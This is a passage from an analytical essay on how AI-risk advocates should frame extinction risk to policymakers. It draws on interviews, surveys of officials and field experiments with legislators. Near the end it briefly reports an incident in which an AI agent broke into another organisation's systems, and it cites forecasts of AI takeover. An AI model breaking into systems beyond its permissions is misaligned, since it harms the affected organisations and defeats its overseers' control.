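Segerie claims that many useful safety measures are already known but that companies and governments aren't applying them. He cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's effort and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to about 19%. These are one forecaster's judgements, but the argument depends only on whether an agreement would reduce the risk. If it would, more work on persuading governments is worth more than another research paper. Segerie cites an estimate that US AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher.

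He describes an official's progress in four stages:

| Stage | The official |
|---|---|
| Level 0 | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem |
| Level 1 | Is convinced that AI poses an existential risk |
| Level 2 | Actively pushes for safety |
| Level 3 | Pushes for it even at some cost, or alone |

Segerie roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums hadn't reached Level 0. He accepted a commenter's eight-step version, which separates private from public concern and a single action from regular effort. The added steps are useful because ridicule matters most to an official who already agrees in private. Explicit framing is meant to move an official up through the levels, while moderated framing is meant to get the action of Level 2 from someone who may never reach Level 1.

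The case for speaking explicitly rests partly on the premise that most officials are uninformed. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, while think tanks act as if the obstacle were persuasion and so worry about respectability. Alfour originated the Direct Institutional Plan, under which the campaign group ControlAI takes the risk straight to legislators. Ball thinks that officials in the circles he knows have heard of AGI and dismissed it. Segerie replied that if they distrust the messenger, the answer is advocates who are independent of American AI companies. He added that Ball himself had changed some minds in Delhi, with a report in hand. Alfour and Ball may each be right about different groups of officials. Officials who have never heard the claim need to hear it, but hearing it again from the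 same sort of person may do little to persuade those who have already rejected it.

Another premise is that officials will drop a measure when it becomes inconvenient if they never learned its purpose. Segerie argues that people can't defend a recommendation passed on to them if they don't understand it, but he gives no example of a measure lost this way. Many measures continue after people have forgotten their purpose, because they have a budget line and staff. Stating the purpose doesn't fully protect a measure either. The US statute that requires an assessment of global catastrophic risk names the risks, but FEMA's troubles could still weaken that requirement.

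The premise is more convincing where officials have discretion. Segerie worries that companies could plainly break the EU's AI Act without facing meaningful penalties, as he thinks has largely happened with the EU's law on social media. To fine a large company and endure the row that follows, a regulator has to believe that the breach matters.

The last premise is that silence about extinction makes the subject harder for anyone to raise. Segerie says that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely with him obscure it in public, and fewer than 1% of submissions to a UN consultation on AI described the danger in terms of extinction. Each organisation gains a little respectability by keeping quiet, but this hurts all of them, because a subject that respectable people avoid continues to sound disreputable. CeSIA did this too when it took the risk page off its website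 and cut the detailed explanation of the risks from its material for the red lines campaign. Segerie now thinks both were mistakes.

One reader urged him to put the warning back, arguing that a staffer who checked the website after a frank meeting would conclude that the danger couldn't be real, or CeSIA would have mentioned it. Segerie answered that the website was mostly meant to help CeSIA gain access, and that restoring the material wasn't a priority. He also accepts being less blunt in some first meetings, if a useful recommendation doesn't depend on understanding catastrophe. The practical disagreement is therefore largely about how soon to speak more plainly.

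He gives little weight to any one conversation. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective persuasion methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Half an hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, should achieve almost nothing. Officials need to hear the same thing several times from independent people. That need makes a return invitation more valuable, which favours caution at first, but a meeting counts towards the repetition only if someone mentions extinction.

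### A layer of officials instead of one leader

Segerie argues that advocates should try to reach about 100 people who set direction and about 1,000 around them, including staffers, cabinet advisers, think-tank researchers and leading journalists, rather than only President Trump. Advocates can't reach Trump directly, and Segerie thinks Trump's views are roughly the average of his advisers'. A law also depends on the adviser who drafts it, the minister who prioritizes it and the office that enforces it. Segerie estimates that most of the top 100 to 1,000 policymakers worldwide have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

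This extends Taylor's warning about prestigious figures with no practical power to those who have plenty of it. But Segerie's list also includes people who aren't practical decision-makers. A journalist can't draft or block a measure, and a cabinet adviser on trade may have no say over AI. Someone with a specific proposal could probably shorten the list to a few dozen names. The longer list makes more sense for a general change in attitude, which might later support several measures.

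He treats persuading these people as mostly separate from persuading the public. One commenter disagreed because elected officials need votes and their staff answer to them. Segerie replied that a French video on superintelligence, which CeSIA had helped bring about, got five million views and prompted some discussion inside the administration, but that CeSIA's policy wins had come from face-to-face conversations. That is fair evidence about the short run, but weaker evidence of what would happen if AI became an issue that decides elections.

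### Losing a seat, and fixing the wrong rules

Segerie says he personally feels the force of the objection that advocates lose access to policy discussions. International institutions invite CeSIA into technical and diplomatic discussions partly because they regard it as a serious organisation, and groups that only campaign can get only so far with them. He replies that mature policy fields have advocates both inside and outside these discussions, so the objection is more about who should do the advocacy than how much there should be. He also thinks that speaking frankly has become much less risky because prominent people have now made public statements about extinction. Those are decent answers for the field as a whole, but each organisation still has to decide which role to take, and will itself lose access if it misjudges how much officials will tolerate.

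Ball's objection is about timing. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks a bias towards action will lock in bad rules, and that the US government is so incompetent and self-serving that light regulation is safer. Segerie attributes the disagreement to different estimates of the probability of a takeover. He argues that if the chance is about even, doing nothing is far more dangerous than adopting a bad rule.

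A high estimate doesn't settle the matter, because a bad rule could make a takeover more likely. If a law requires tests that no longer detect the danger, companies can pass them and regulators can relax. A commenter suggested this might happen because today's tests may not suit systems that keep learning after release. Segerie reasonably answered that anyone would need testing and incident reports to discover the problem. This is a stronger argument for rules that collect information and are easy to revise than for detailed technical standards that take years to change.

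Segerie also discusses the AI researcher Richard Ngo's worry that alarm without concrete proposals can feed the race to build AI and encourage people to start new companies. Segerie partly agrees, but says advocates now have proposals ready. A government could still hear the alarm, ignore the proposals and decide to get the technology first.

### Insiders and outsiders

Different groups can present the two framings. ControlAI works as an outsider. Segerie reports that Samuel Buteau, working alone for the group in Canada, followed its plan, got a cross-party group of MPs to sign a public statement and triggered parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. CeSIA works mostly as an insider. It is helping the EU's AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation, a nearer-term risk that gives it a reason to meet regularly with officials.

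Some groups have an outsider describe the risks for them. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside international AI summits, brought officials to hear the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%. Some of the officials left shaken. Segerie recommends this approach to organisations that won't name the risks themselves. An extreme speaker may make the hosts look measured or make the whole event look cranky, and officials who leave shaken won't necessarily act.

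Having both insiders and outsiders works only if officials can tell the two groups apart and the insiders don't deny their own views when asked. It also works less well if the groups attack each other. Stix and Maas warned that after public quarrels, policymakers may treat a community of experts as a set of competing interest groups. They gave the example of nanotechnology, where a 2003 dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley became a caricature of the whole field. Segerie would like insiders and outsiders to agree on one demand, and thinks the choice of demand may matter less than the agreement.

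### Who decides what counts as an existential risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) questioned whether existential-risk researchers are entitled to press their concerns on governments. The argument so far has assumed that the researchers are entitled to do this and are right about the danger. Cremer and Kemp argued that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism (the view that enhanced successors to humans would be valuable), a utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total wellbeing, and an overriding concern for the very long term. Few people hold all three. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors fund much of it.

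These values can affect what counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp point out that under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as nuclear extinction would be. The values can also affect which remedies researchers recommend. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord treated AI as the largest existential risk of the century, and recommended research into safe AGI over delaying or stopping its development. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, repeated this advice in a report for British policymakers. An official reading it might not notice that the advice depends on a judgement about whether the technology is worth the danger.

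Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that being unrepresentative doesn't make the researchers wrong. Climate scientists are unrepresentative too, but governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, and nobody does anything similar for existential risk. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of researchers and public deliberation over which risks are worth taking. They also want to separate the study of how people might die out from arguments about what future people should have.

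Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree extinction is bad, so saying "this could kill everyone" relies on few unusual values, whereas appealing to humanity's "potential" relies on more of them and makes them less visible. They also consider values easier to challenge when stated openly, which counts against moderated framing when it hides the researcher's reason.

But they also have a worry about explicit framing beyond the one from securitisation theory. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers, and they think the risk of extinction would be the perfect excuse. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where executives used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. A campaigner who tells a minister that everyone may die should therefore say just as clearly which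 powers the government doesn't need.

Criticism from inside the field may also be rarer than it should be. In a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper, including disputes over whether it would put off funders. If others kept quiet for similar reasons, officials may see more agreement among these experts than there is.

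### Whether the warnings help AI companies

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, thinks that talk of extinction mainly serves the AI industry. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to a possible future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

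Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, some executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later, she praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

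The order of events suggests that the warning caused the weakening but doesn't prove it. European governments had other reasons to go easy on AI companies, including fear of falling behind the United States. Kayser-Bril's argument also seems to conflict with the case for moderated framing, which assumes that politicians shy away from talk of extinction. He thinks they probably found extinction more relatable than statistical bias. Both could be true if politicians find it easier to repeat a warning in a speech than to act on it.

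Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the wider claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter, so the team has a stake in the debate. In their reconstruction, such talk has four effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future systems. The argument also depends on the premise that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

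They found most of this poorly supported. Investment in generative AI soared, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives were already prominent, and many academics also signed the May 2023 statement. They noted that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also argued that attention is not always zero-sum, since worry about one danger can spread to others.

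They conceded that some distraction is possible, especially if the talk is abstract, concerns only future systems and belittles present harms. Some choices also conflict directly. For example, money spent on removing bias from training data would do nothing about loss of control. Attention is closer to zero-sum in a half-hour meeting or the last week of negotiations over a law than across a whole society. The Newsom example gives little support to explicit framing, since the bill about catastrophe was the one that failed.

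Even if Kayser-Bril is wrong about the companies' motives, officials may share his suspicion. After Mythos, ministerial advisers asked Segerie whether it was just hype. Segerie had to concede that Anthropic is good at marketing before persuading them that the trend was real, which was easier for someone who didn't work for an AI company.

### A comparison with invented numbers

The premises can pull in opposite directions, so it is useful to put them into one calculation:

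value = offices approached × share who meet × share persuaded × share who act × chance the measure lasts − harm to later access

The unit is one lasting measure, such as a testing requirement that is still in force ten years later. Harm is the number of lasting measures lost because offices stop answering. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Moderated framing | Explicit framing |
|---|---|---|
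| Offices approached | 200 | 200 |
| Share who meet | 40% | 25% |
| Share of those persuaded | 50% | 20% |
| Share of those who act | 20% | 50% |
| Chance the measure lasts | 30% | 60% |
| Lasting measures before harm | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Harm to later access | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Value | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Moderated framing gets more meetings and persuades more people. Explicit framing persuades fewer, but they are likelier to act and to defend the measure afterwards. Moderated framing wins narrowly here, and a change to a single input can reverse that or widen the gap:

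| One change | Moderated framing | Explicit framing |
|---|---|---|
| Moderated measures last 20% of the time | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Explicit requests get a meeting 35% of the time | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Explicit framing does half as much harm | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Explicit framing persuades only 10% | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The two framings come out equal if moderated measures last 27.5% of the time instead of 30%, and nobody knows that figure to within ten percentage points.

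The formula also treats every measure as equally useful. If the measures that officials adopt for a smaller risk do only half as much about the larger one, the total for moderated framing falls from 2.2 to 1.0. Another problem is that the formula doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose that 0.7 of the harm from explicit framing falls on other organisations. A group that counts only its own losses will value its campaign at 2.7 and go ahead, although moderated framing would have been slightly better for the field as a whole. The formula also leaves out the benefit to the whole field when the subject becomes easier to raise.

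If insiders and outsiders split the work, approaching 100 offices each without affecting one another, the total is 2.1. Suppose the outsiders' campaign makes officials want someone calm to explain it, and the share who meet the insiders rises from 40% to 50%. The total is then 2.4, better than either framing alone. If the campaign instead makes officials wary of the whole field and the share falls to 30%, the total is 1.8, worse than either framing alone.

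## What policymakers say in interviews and surveys

Advocates on both sides of the framing dispute can cite meetings that went their way, but a few researchers have questioned officials directly. Hardly any of their questions mention extinction, and the respondents are seldom typical. Still, the answers give some idea of which words officials can use at work and when agreement between parties breaks down.

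### Sixteen interviews

From late 2019 into 2020, Nathan and Hyams of the University of Warwick interviewed sixteen people whose jobs covered the governance of AI or biotechnology for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021). They spoke to civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and to people in business and civil society. They began with trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then found further interviewees through the first ones. This got them access to some very senior people, but it also favoured people who know one another and are willing to talk to an academic for up to eighty minutes. They asked open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them, and what stood in the way. They then labelled the ideas in the transcripts and grouped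 them into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

The interviewees were sceptical about governments' readiness. A UN official working on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". In late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, an epidemiologist who advised governments recalled that the United States had changed how it thought about threats only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared the world would treat pandemics the same way.

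The interviewees needed little persuading that the danger was real. Nathan and Hyams compared the problem to climate policy, where senior officials have long accepted the science but still don't act decisively. This is some evidence against Segerie's view that many policymakers haven't heard the warning. However, his estimate covered diplomats and officials in general, whereas the interviewees' jobs involved dangerous technologies.

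Nathan and Hyams group the interviewees' explanations for inaction under realism. Some were about power, such as competition between states and a government's duty to put its own citizens first. Others were more mundane. The epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because budget-setters treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about the next thing. If that is right, part of the neglect is accidental, and a short, usable draft could help a legislator who doesn't object to a measure but lacks the time to write it.

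Officials dealing with specific problems also had little patience for sweeping ideas. Asked whether Covid-19 had changed their view of future threats, a British research official soon turned to practical lessons, such as avoiding red tape. A leading AI policymaker said it was hard to have a meaningful conversation "in very general terms". A researcher who offers such officials a general theory of catastrophe but no measure to adopt will probably get a polite hearing but no action.

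Several interviewees were more hopeful about action outside government, through codes of conduct, research funders, insurers, banks and sovereign wealth funds. Taylor had come to a similar view at ALLFED. Academics often propose new public bodies to speak for future generations, but the interviewees hardly mentioned them. Nathan and Hyams wondered whether officials avoid thinking about reforms to their own institutions.

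### Words that officials can use

The interviewees thought individuals could still have influence, often through language. The UN health official described someone from a health ministry asking the treasury for money for "preparedness". Treasury officials want to know what the word means and what return they will get, but they have no standard definition. Both ministries may want to prevent a pandemic, but the request fails because one of them can't turn it into a budget line. To avoid this problem, ALLFED could tell a finance ministry how much grain a reserve would hold and what it would cost each year before discussing volcanoes.

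Interviewees were divided over the term "global catastrophic risk". One said that it "scares" senior leaders and that policymakers who work on reducing risks would find it "too far out". This person suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead, using the term from statistics and finance for the unlikely, extreme end of a range of outcomes. The same interviewee had raised the dangers of AGI with decision-makers, so they shared the concern behind the original term.

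Another interviewee, who had left the civil service for a nonprofit, hoped that within three to five years they could tell a four-star general, "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk", without looking like "a doomsday prepper". Both interviewees saw the words as a handicap at the time, but the first wanted to avoid them, while this one wanted people to get used to them.

Both were describing how other people react, and neither was a general or minister who had been put off. Nathan and Hyams nonetheless concluded that familiar terms such as risk assessment and foresight were more likely to persuade policymakers. That is plausible and agrees with what Taylor reported, but a few second-hand remarks are weak evidence. "Tail risk" also implies that the event is unlikely, so a researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover near one in two would misdescribe their own view by using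 the term.

Nathan and Hyams also argued that the choice of words should depend on the obstacle. Where officials neglect a risk by accident, an insider can fix the problem in terms the officials already use, and talk of global catastrophe may get in the way. Where the obstacle is military competition, economic rivalry or the electoral cycle, rewording a memo will not remove it. Change then needs support from politicians or voters, and the language of global catastrophe may help by making the public aware of these risks as a category. Nathan and Hyams did not test this argument, but it fits the division of labour between insiders and outsiders better than a single rule for everyone would.

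Prominent people may help with the second task even if they have no power over any policy measure. Several interviewees mentioned the influence of speeches and articles by famous policy figures. Nathan and Hyams gave the example of a 2018 magazine article on AI by Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State. Kissinger could not have drafted or blocked a rule on AI by then, but an official could cite his article without looking odd.

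Conversations can also have effects that nobody can trace. One interviewee with UN experience thought that slightly changing how a future adviser to a sovereign wealth fund saw the world might be the most influential thing they ever did, but added, "But I'll never know." This fits Weiss's idea of conceptual use. Believing in such effects is also convenient for people whose meetings have produced no visible results.

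### A few words in a directive

The most concrete success in the study came through a senior congressional aide. An interviewee who worked to influence legislators said the aide had become convinced that certain aspects of global catastrophic risk should be taken more seriously, although the member of Congress "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues". The interviewee helped the aide make a small change to the wording of a directive, and the new wording committed a significant amount of money to ethics research on one of those aspects.

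By this measure the aide was the practical decision-maker, although the member had the title and the vote. An advocate who had spent the year trying to meet the member would have been on something like Taylor's Yellow Brick Road. The story gives only qualified support to moderated framing, because an argument about catastrophic risk persuaded the aide. Few other people had to accept that argument, since the change was small and funded research. A clause restricting a large company would have drawn much more attention.

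Nathan and Hyams heard the story from the person who claimed partial credit. They did not identify the member, the directive or the sum, so an outsider can't check whether the money was spent, or whether it would have gone to similar research anyway. People also tell success stories like this one more readily than stories about aides who lost interest.

The arrangement was probably fragile too. The 12,000 aides on Capitol Hill are 27 years old on average, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI* (2026). Many will soon move to other jobs, and a member who never cared about the issue has little reason to defend the wording after the aide leaves.

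### Scientists who would rather not be involved

Expert evidence can reach policymakers only if experts are willing to give it. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) reports interviews with fifteen AI and biotechnology researchers, about four-fifths of them in the United States and the rest in the EU. More than a third were at the top of their field.

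Many interviewees described what Nathan and Hyams called an engineering mindset, a preference for understanding and building things that leaves little interest in rules. A senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing". A microbiologist who had moved into policy said that most scientists keep their heads down and do the work. Pay also draws people away from policy. One interviewee described technically skilled people who went to Washington out of interest in policy, then returned to research in California for the salary.

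Yet the same interviewees had many opinions about governance, from DNA screening to the legal status of advanced AI. They tended to present themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues, and often criticised a neighbouring field more readily than their own. Nathan and Hyams thought this unfortunate, because the people developing a technology are best placed to change it before it becomes entrenched. They suggested that scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, or that the study may have attracted the minority who care. The study had only fifteen participants, all volunteers, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

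If the first explanation is right, existential-risk organisations could find more expert witnesses just by asking. One biologist's experience suggests how to approach them. He improved safety practices by finding arrangements that also served his colleagues' interests, and said he was "not trying to convince anybody". He also helped set up a voluntary consortium of companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. He had to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it. The interviewees said the consortium covered about 80% of orders, which is an achievement for a voluntary scheme but leaves a gap that a malicious buyer could exploit.

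### What surveys of officials measure

Sixteen interviews can show that some officials hold a view, but not how common it is. Surveys could measure that, but usually too few of the right people answer.

Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), an early survey on AI conducted by YouGov, found that 44% of British MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society.

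*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023. It identified only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, in which Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving vehicles and automated surgery. Approval varied widely by use. An official's view of self-driving cars is a poor guide to their reaction to a warning of catastrophe. Local officials also rarely make the practical decisions on AI, although they might make those on emergency food or shelter.

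Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported on an anonymous poll that forty state legislators answered in March. Most used AI in their work, but they were undecided about how to regulate it and who should do so. This looks like an opportunity for advocates with a clear proposal, since these legislators have no existing position to abandon.

Congressional aides seemed surer. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a survey in which 57% wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties, while President Trump was pressing to block most state rules. But few people would reject an option described as "reasonable", and the question was about who should regulate AI, not which dangers the rules should cover. Aides may also want a law without expecting one. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*,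 a survey from about 2024, only 13% of respondents thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, while 82% thought it was likely to pass a bill to reauthorise the aviation regulator.

The survey closest to existential risk is also from 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and people then serving in government, and that 93% had worked on AI policy. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Over half thought the risk of a catastrophe from loss of control was at or above the level they found acceptable. 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk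 from biological weapons, which surprised a health security adviser who had found less agreement among biologists.

This is close to the audience that the former civil servant of 2020 hoped to address. These people would not find it strange if a visitor raised loss of control. But "at or above" combines people who find the risk just tolerable with people who find it intolerable, and only the second group has a clear reason to want a change of course. The survey opened soon after the launch of Mythos, when AI risks were in the news. It closed just before an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which an AI agent broke into another organisation's systems, so opinions may have changed again since.

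The sponsor also had an interest in the subject. Tkeshelashvili (2026) acknowledges in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the Future of Life Institute supported the project and was a partner in it. The institute's involvement may have affected which questions the survey included and who agreed to answer seventy of them, but it doesn't make the answers false.

None of these surveys recorded what the respondents did afterwards. An official can sincerely tell a pollster that a risk is unacceptable and still approve the next budget unchanged. Campaigners' records of meetings sometimes include what officials did later, but campaigners have even more reason to look for signs of success.

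### How AI becomes partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, compared what US state legislators said in a survey with how legislators behaved when a bill came up. In December 2021 they emailed the survey to 7,355 legislators, following up an earlier email experiment. Only 129 offices replied, about 2%. The sample was similar to the full population in sex and length of service but had more Republicans (65% against 54%). These comparisons can't show whether the people who replied were unusually interested in AI.

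General questions produced agreement. Some 96% supported the careful management of AI, which is hard to oppose, and 65% thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait. More specific questions divided the parties on some subjects and not on others:

| Share of state legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern | 76% | 70% |
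| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Thought risks outweighed benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Thought risks outweighed benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Thought risks outweighed benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The sample had only about 43 Democrats, so the small differences between the parties mean little. The large differences appear where the parties already disagreed about police, defence or the size of government.

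Jacobson and colleagues then studied four AI regulations that became law between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a Republican sponsored a bill to regulate software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that such tools were free of bias. Opponents doubted that the software was racially biased, and one called the bill a solution in search of a problem. The sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and he dropped the requirement to prove the tools unbiased. The amended bill, which required the tools to be open to public inspection, passed unanimously.

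Idaho's sponsor moderated his framing, but he also had to concede changes to the measure itself to win votes, whereas ALLFED only reworded a passage. The bail insurance industry, which would lose business if courts used the software to release more people, also helped the bill. An industry that stands to lose from a new technology can be an effective ally for regulation, especially with Republicans, though its support may last only while regulation serves its interests.

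Bipartisan agreement on AI rules can break down, as it did in Illinois. In 2019, legislators from both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have seen a weak rule as a first step, and Republicans as a way to head off a stronger one. Stix and Maas had warned of this kind of breakdown.

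In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set insurers and business groups against civil rights and consumer organisations. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition by police and schools, and only two witnesses opposed it. More Republicans voted for it than for the insurance bill, including some who had spoken against the earlier bill. Academics may have helped, since legislators of both parties ranked them second among the groups worth hearing on AI's ethical and social effects. But the second bill covered public bodies rather than private firms, and the companies selling the software were poorly organised, so we can't tell how much the academics' testimony mattered.

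Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things can set off a partisan reaction: the definition of the problem, the policy tool, the people involved, and the existing policy field the issue becomes attached to. Advocates can sometimes choose the field, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". For instance, adding schools to the Colorado bill moved it partly out of the usual argument about crime. Because the study covered only laws that passed, it can't show how often partisanship prevented a bill from passing, or whether a different field would have helped such a bill pass.

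None of the four laws dealt with catastrophe, but the pattern suggests that loss of control has an advantage as a subject because it is a new problem that neither party had claimed when it first reached legislators. The remedies lack this advantage, because licensing and limits on the most capable systems are the kind of formal regulation that divided legislators in the survey. An advocate could therefore convince both parties of the danger and then lose one party's support by proposing a remedy. This would look like a failure of explicit framing even if the wording had nothing to do with it.

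Political positions on AI are becoming less flexible. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had said that people can rarely make a difference once such positions have "crystallised". Jacobson and colleagues note that AI developers now lobby in a more coordinated way, and that the US government's AI Safety Institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. A phrase that sounded neutral in 2022 can now suggest which political side the speaker is on, so advice on wording may go out of date within a few years.

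Voters seem less divided than this suggests. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Such broad agreement may be as vague as the legislators' support for careful management.

Disagreements within a party can matter as much as those between parties. In Republican-dominated Utah, a 2026 bill would have required leading AI companies to publish their plans for reducing harm to children and the public, the kind of light requirement that had united legislators elsewhere. The White House sent the state's Republican lawmakers a one-sentence memo calling the bill "unfixable", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards*.

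## Field experiments on lawmakers and officials

Surveys of officials and campaigners' accounts of successful meetings cannot show what effect a particular approach had. Advocates usually meet people who are already inclined to listen. If eight out of ten offices responded well to a frank talk about extinction, the talk may have persuaded them, or they may have agreed to meet because they were already worried. ControlAI can count the legislators who sign its statements, but it cannot count how many would have signed after a milder request.

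The bias can also make outreach look less effective than it is, as it will if an organisation sends its best speaker to the most hostile offices. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, explain that political donations can look more useful than they are if interest groups give mostly to legislators who agree with them and would have met them anyway, or less useful if the groups give mostly to doubtful legislators.

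In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which approach each office receives. With enough offices, the groups will be similar on average in party, seniority and prior interest, so the approach is the likely cause of any large difference in how they respond. Researchers have run a few such experiments on people in government. In some, they measured only whether an office paid attention, and in others, whether a senior person came to a meeting or a government adopted a policy.

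### Emails about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on how to get legislators' attention, which Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff ran before their survey of state legislators. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. There were three kinds of email, each written in two frames, one about economic and technological competition and the other about social and ethical effects. The first kind told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The second gave neutral facts and a fact sheet. The third, a control, only described the think tank and linked to its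 website. The Schiffs counted clicks on the links to further material, webinar registrations and attendance.

Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The Schiffs concluded that the two worked equally well, which surprised them because AI is so technical.

These are relative increases, and neither the paper's abstract nor the Schiffs' summary for a London School of Economics blog gives the share of control offices that engaged. If that share were, hypothetically, 3%, a 34% rise would mean about one more office engaging for every hundred emails. If it were 30%, the rise would mean about ten more. Without the actual share, an advocate can use the result to choose between two emails, but not to decide whether sending emails is worthwhile.

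Legislators engaged equally with the ethical and competitive frames, regardless of party. The experiment may have missed a small difference, but advocates probably don't need to mention a race with China to get legislators' attention. This matters if talk of rivalry makes governments less willing to cooperate, as securitisation theory suggests.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the emails, and so did states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The Schiffs saw a dilemma, because the legislatures that most need outside information often have the fewest people to read it. The greater interest in states without AI laws fits Dye's finding that Congress calls on academics more when a subject is unfamiliar. It also suggests that the same emails might get less engagement now that more states have passed such laws.

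The Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *Advancing relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four randomised trials in which researchers emailed fact sheets to state legislators and to state and federal staffers, on subjects such as Covid-19 and police violence. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line, and choosing recipients by committee, most often raised engagement. But all these trials measured attention, such as whether recipients clicked on a link, and not whether they agreed to anything.

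### Who comes to the meeting

Kalla and Broockman tested access more directly. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, sought cosponsors in the US House of Representatives for a bill banning a chemical. The group wrote to the schedulers of 191 representatives, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO Action members, all of them political donors, had agreed to attend a meeting.

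The emails were identical except for a few words. Schedulers in 64 randomly chosen offices read that the visitors were "local campaign donors", while those in the other 127 read that they were "local constituents". Neither version claimed that anyone had given money to that representative. The group then recorded the most senior person each office made available.

| Most senior person offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
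|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Deputy chief of staff, legislative director or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or higher | 30.7% | 37.5% |
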